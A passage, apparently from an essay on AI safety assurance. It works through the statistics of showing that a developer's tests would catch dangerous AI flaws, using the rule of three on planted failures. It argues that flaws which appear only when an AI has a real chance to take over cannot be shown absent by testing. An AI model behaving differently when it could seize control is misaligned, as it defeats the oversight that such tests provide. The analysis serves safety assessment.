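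That can be a demanding standard. If a regulator will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the developer puts p at 10%, the developer must show that t is at least 99.9%. By the rule of three, the developer would have to plant about 3,000 failures and catch every one, and real failures might still be harder to spot than planted ones. For the flaws that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which appear only when an AI has a real chance to take over, no number of planted failures would be enough. The developer would have to rely on an argument about the design, and a known theoretical flaw would count against it.

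Coral asks Amber's company for something similar on a smaller scale. She doesn't expect its first security plan to be right. She wants the company to write down its main assumptions, decide which to test first, and say in advance which results it should treat as warnings.
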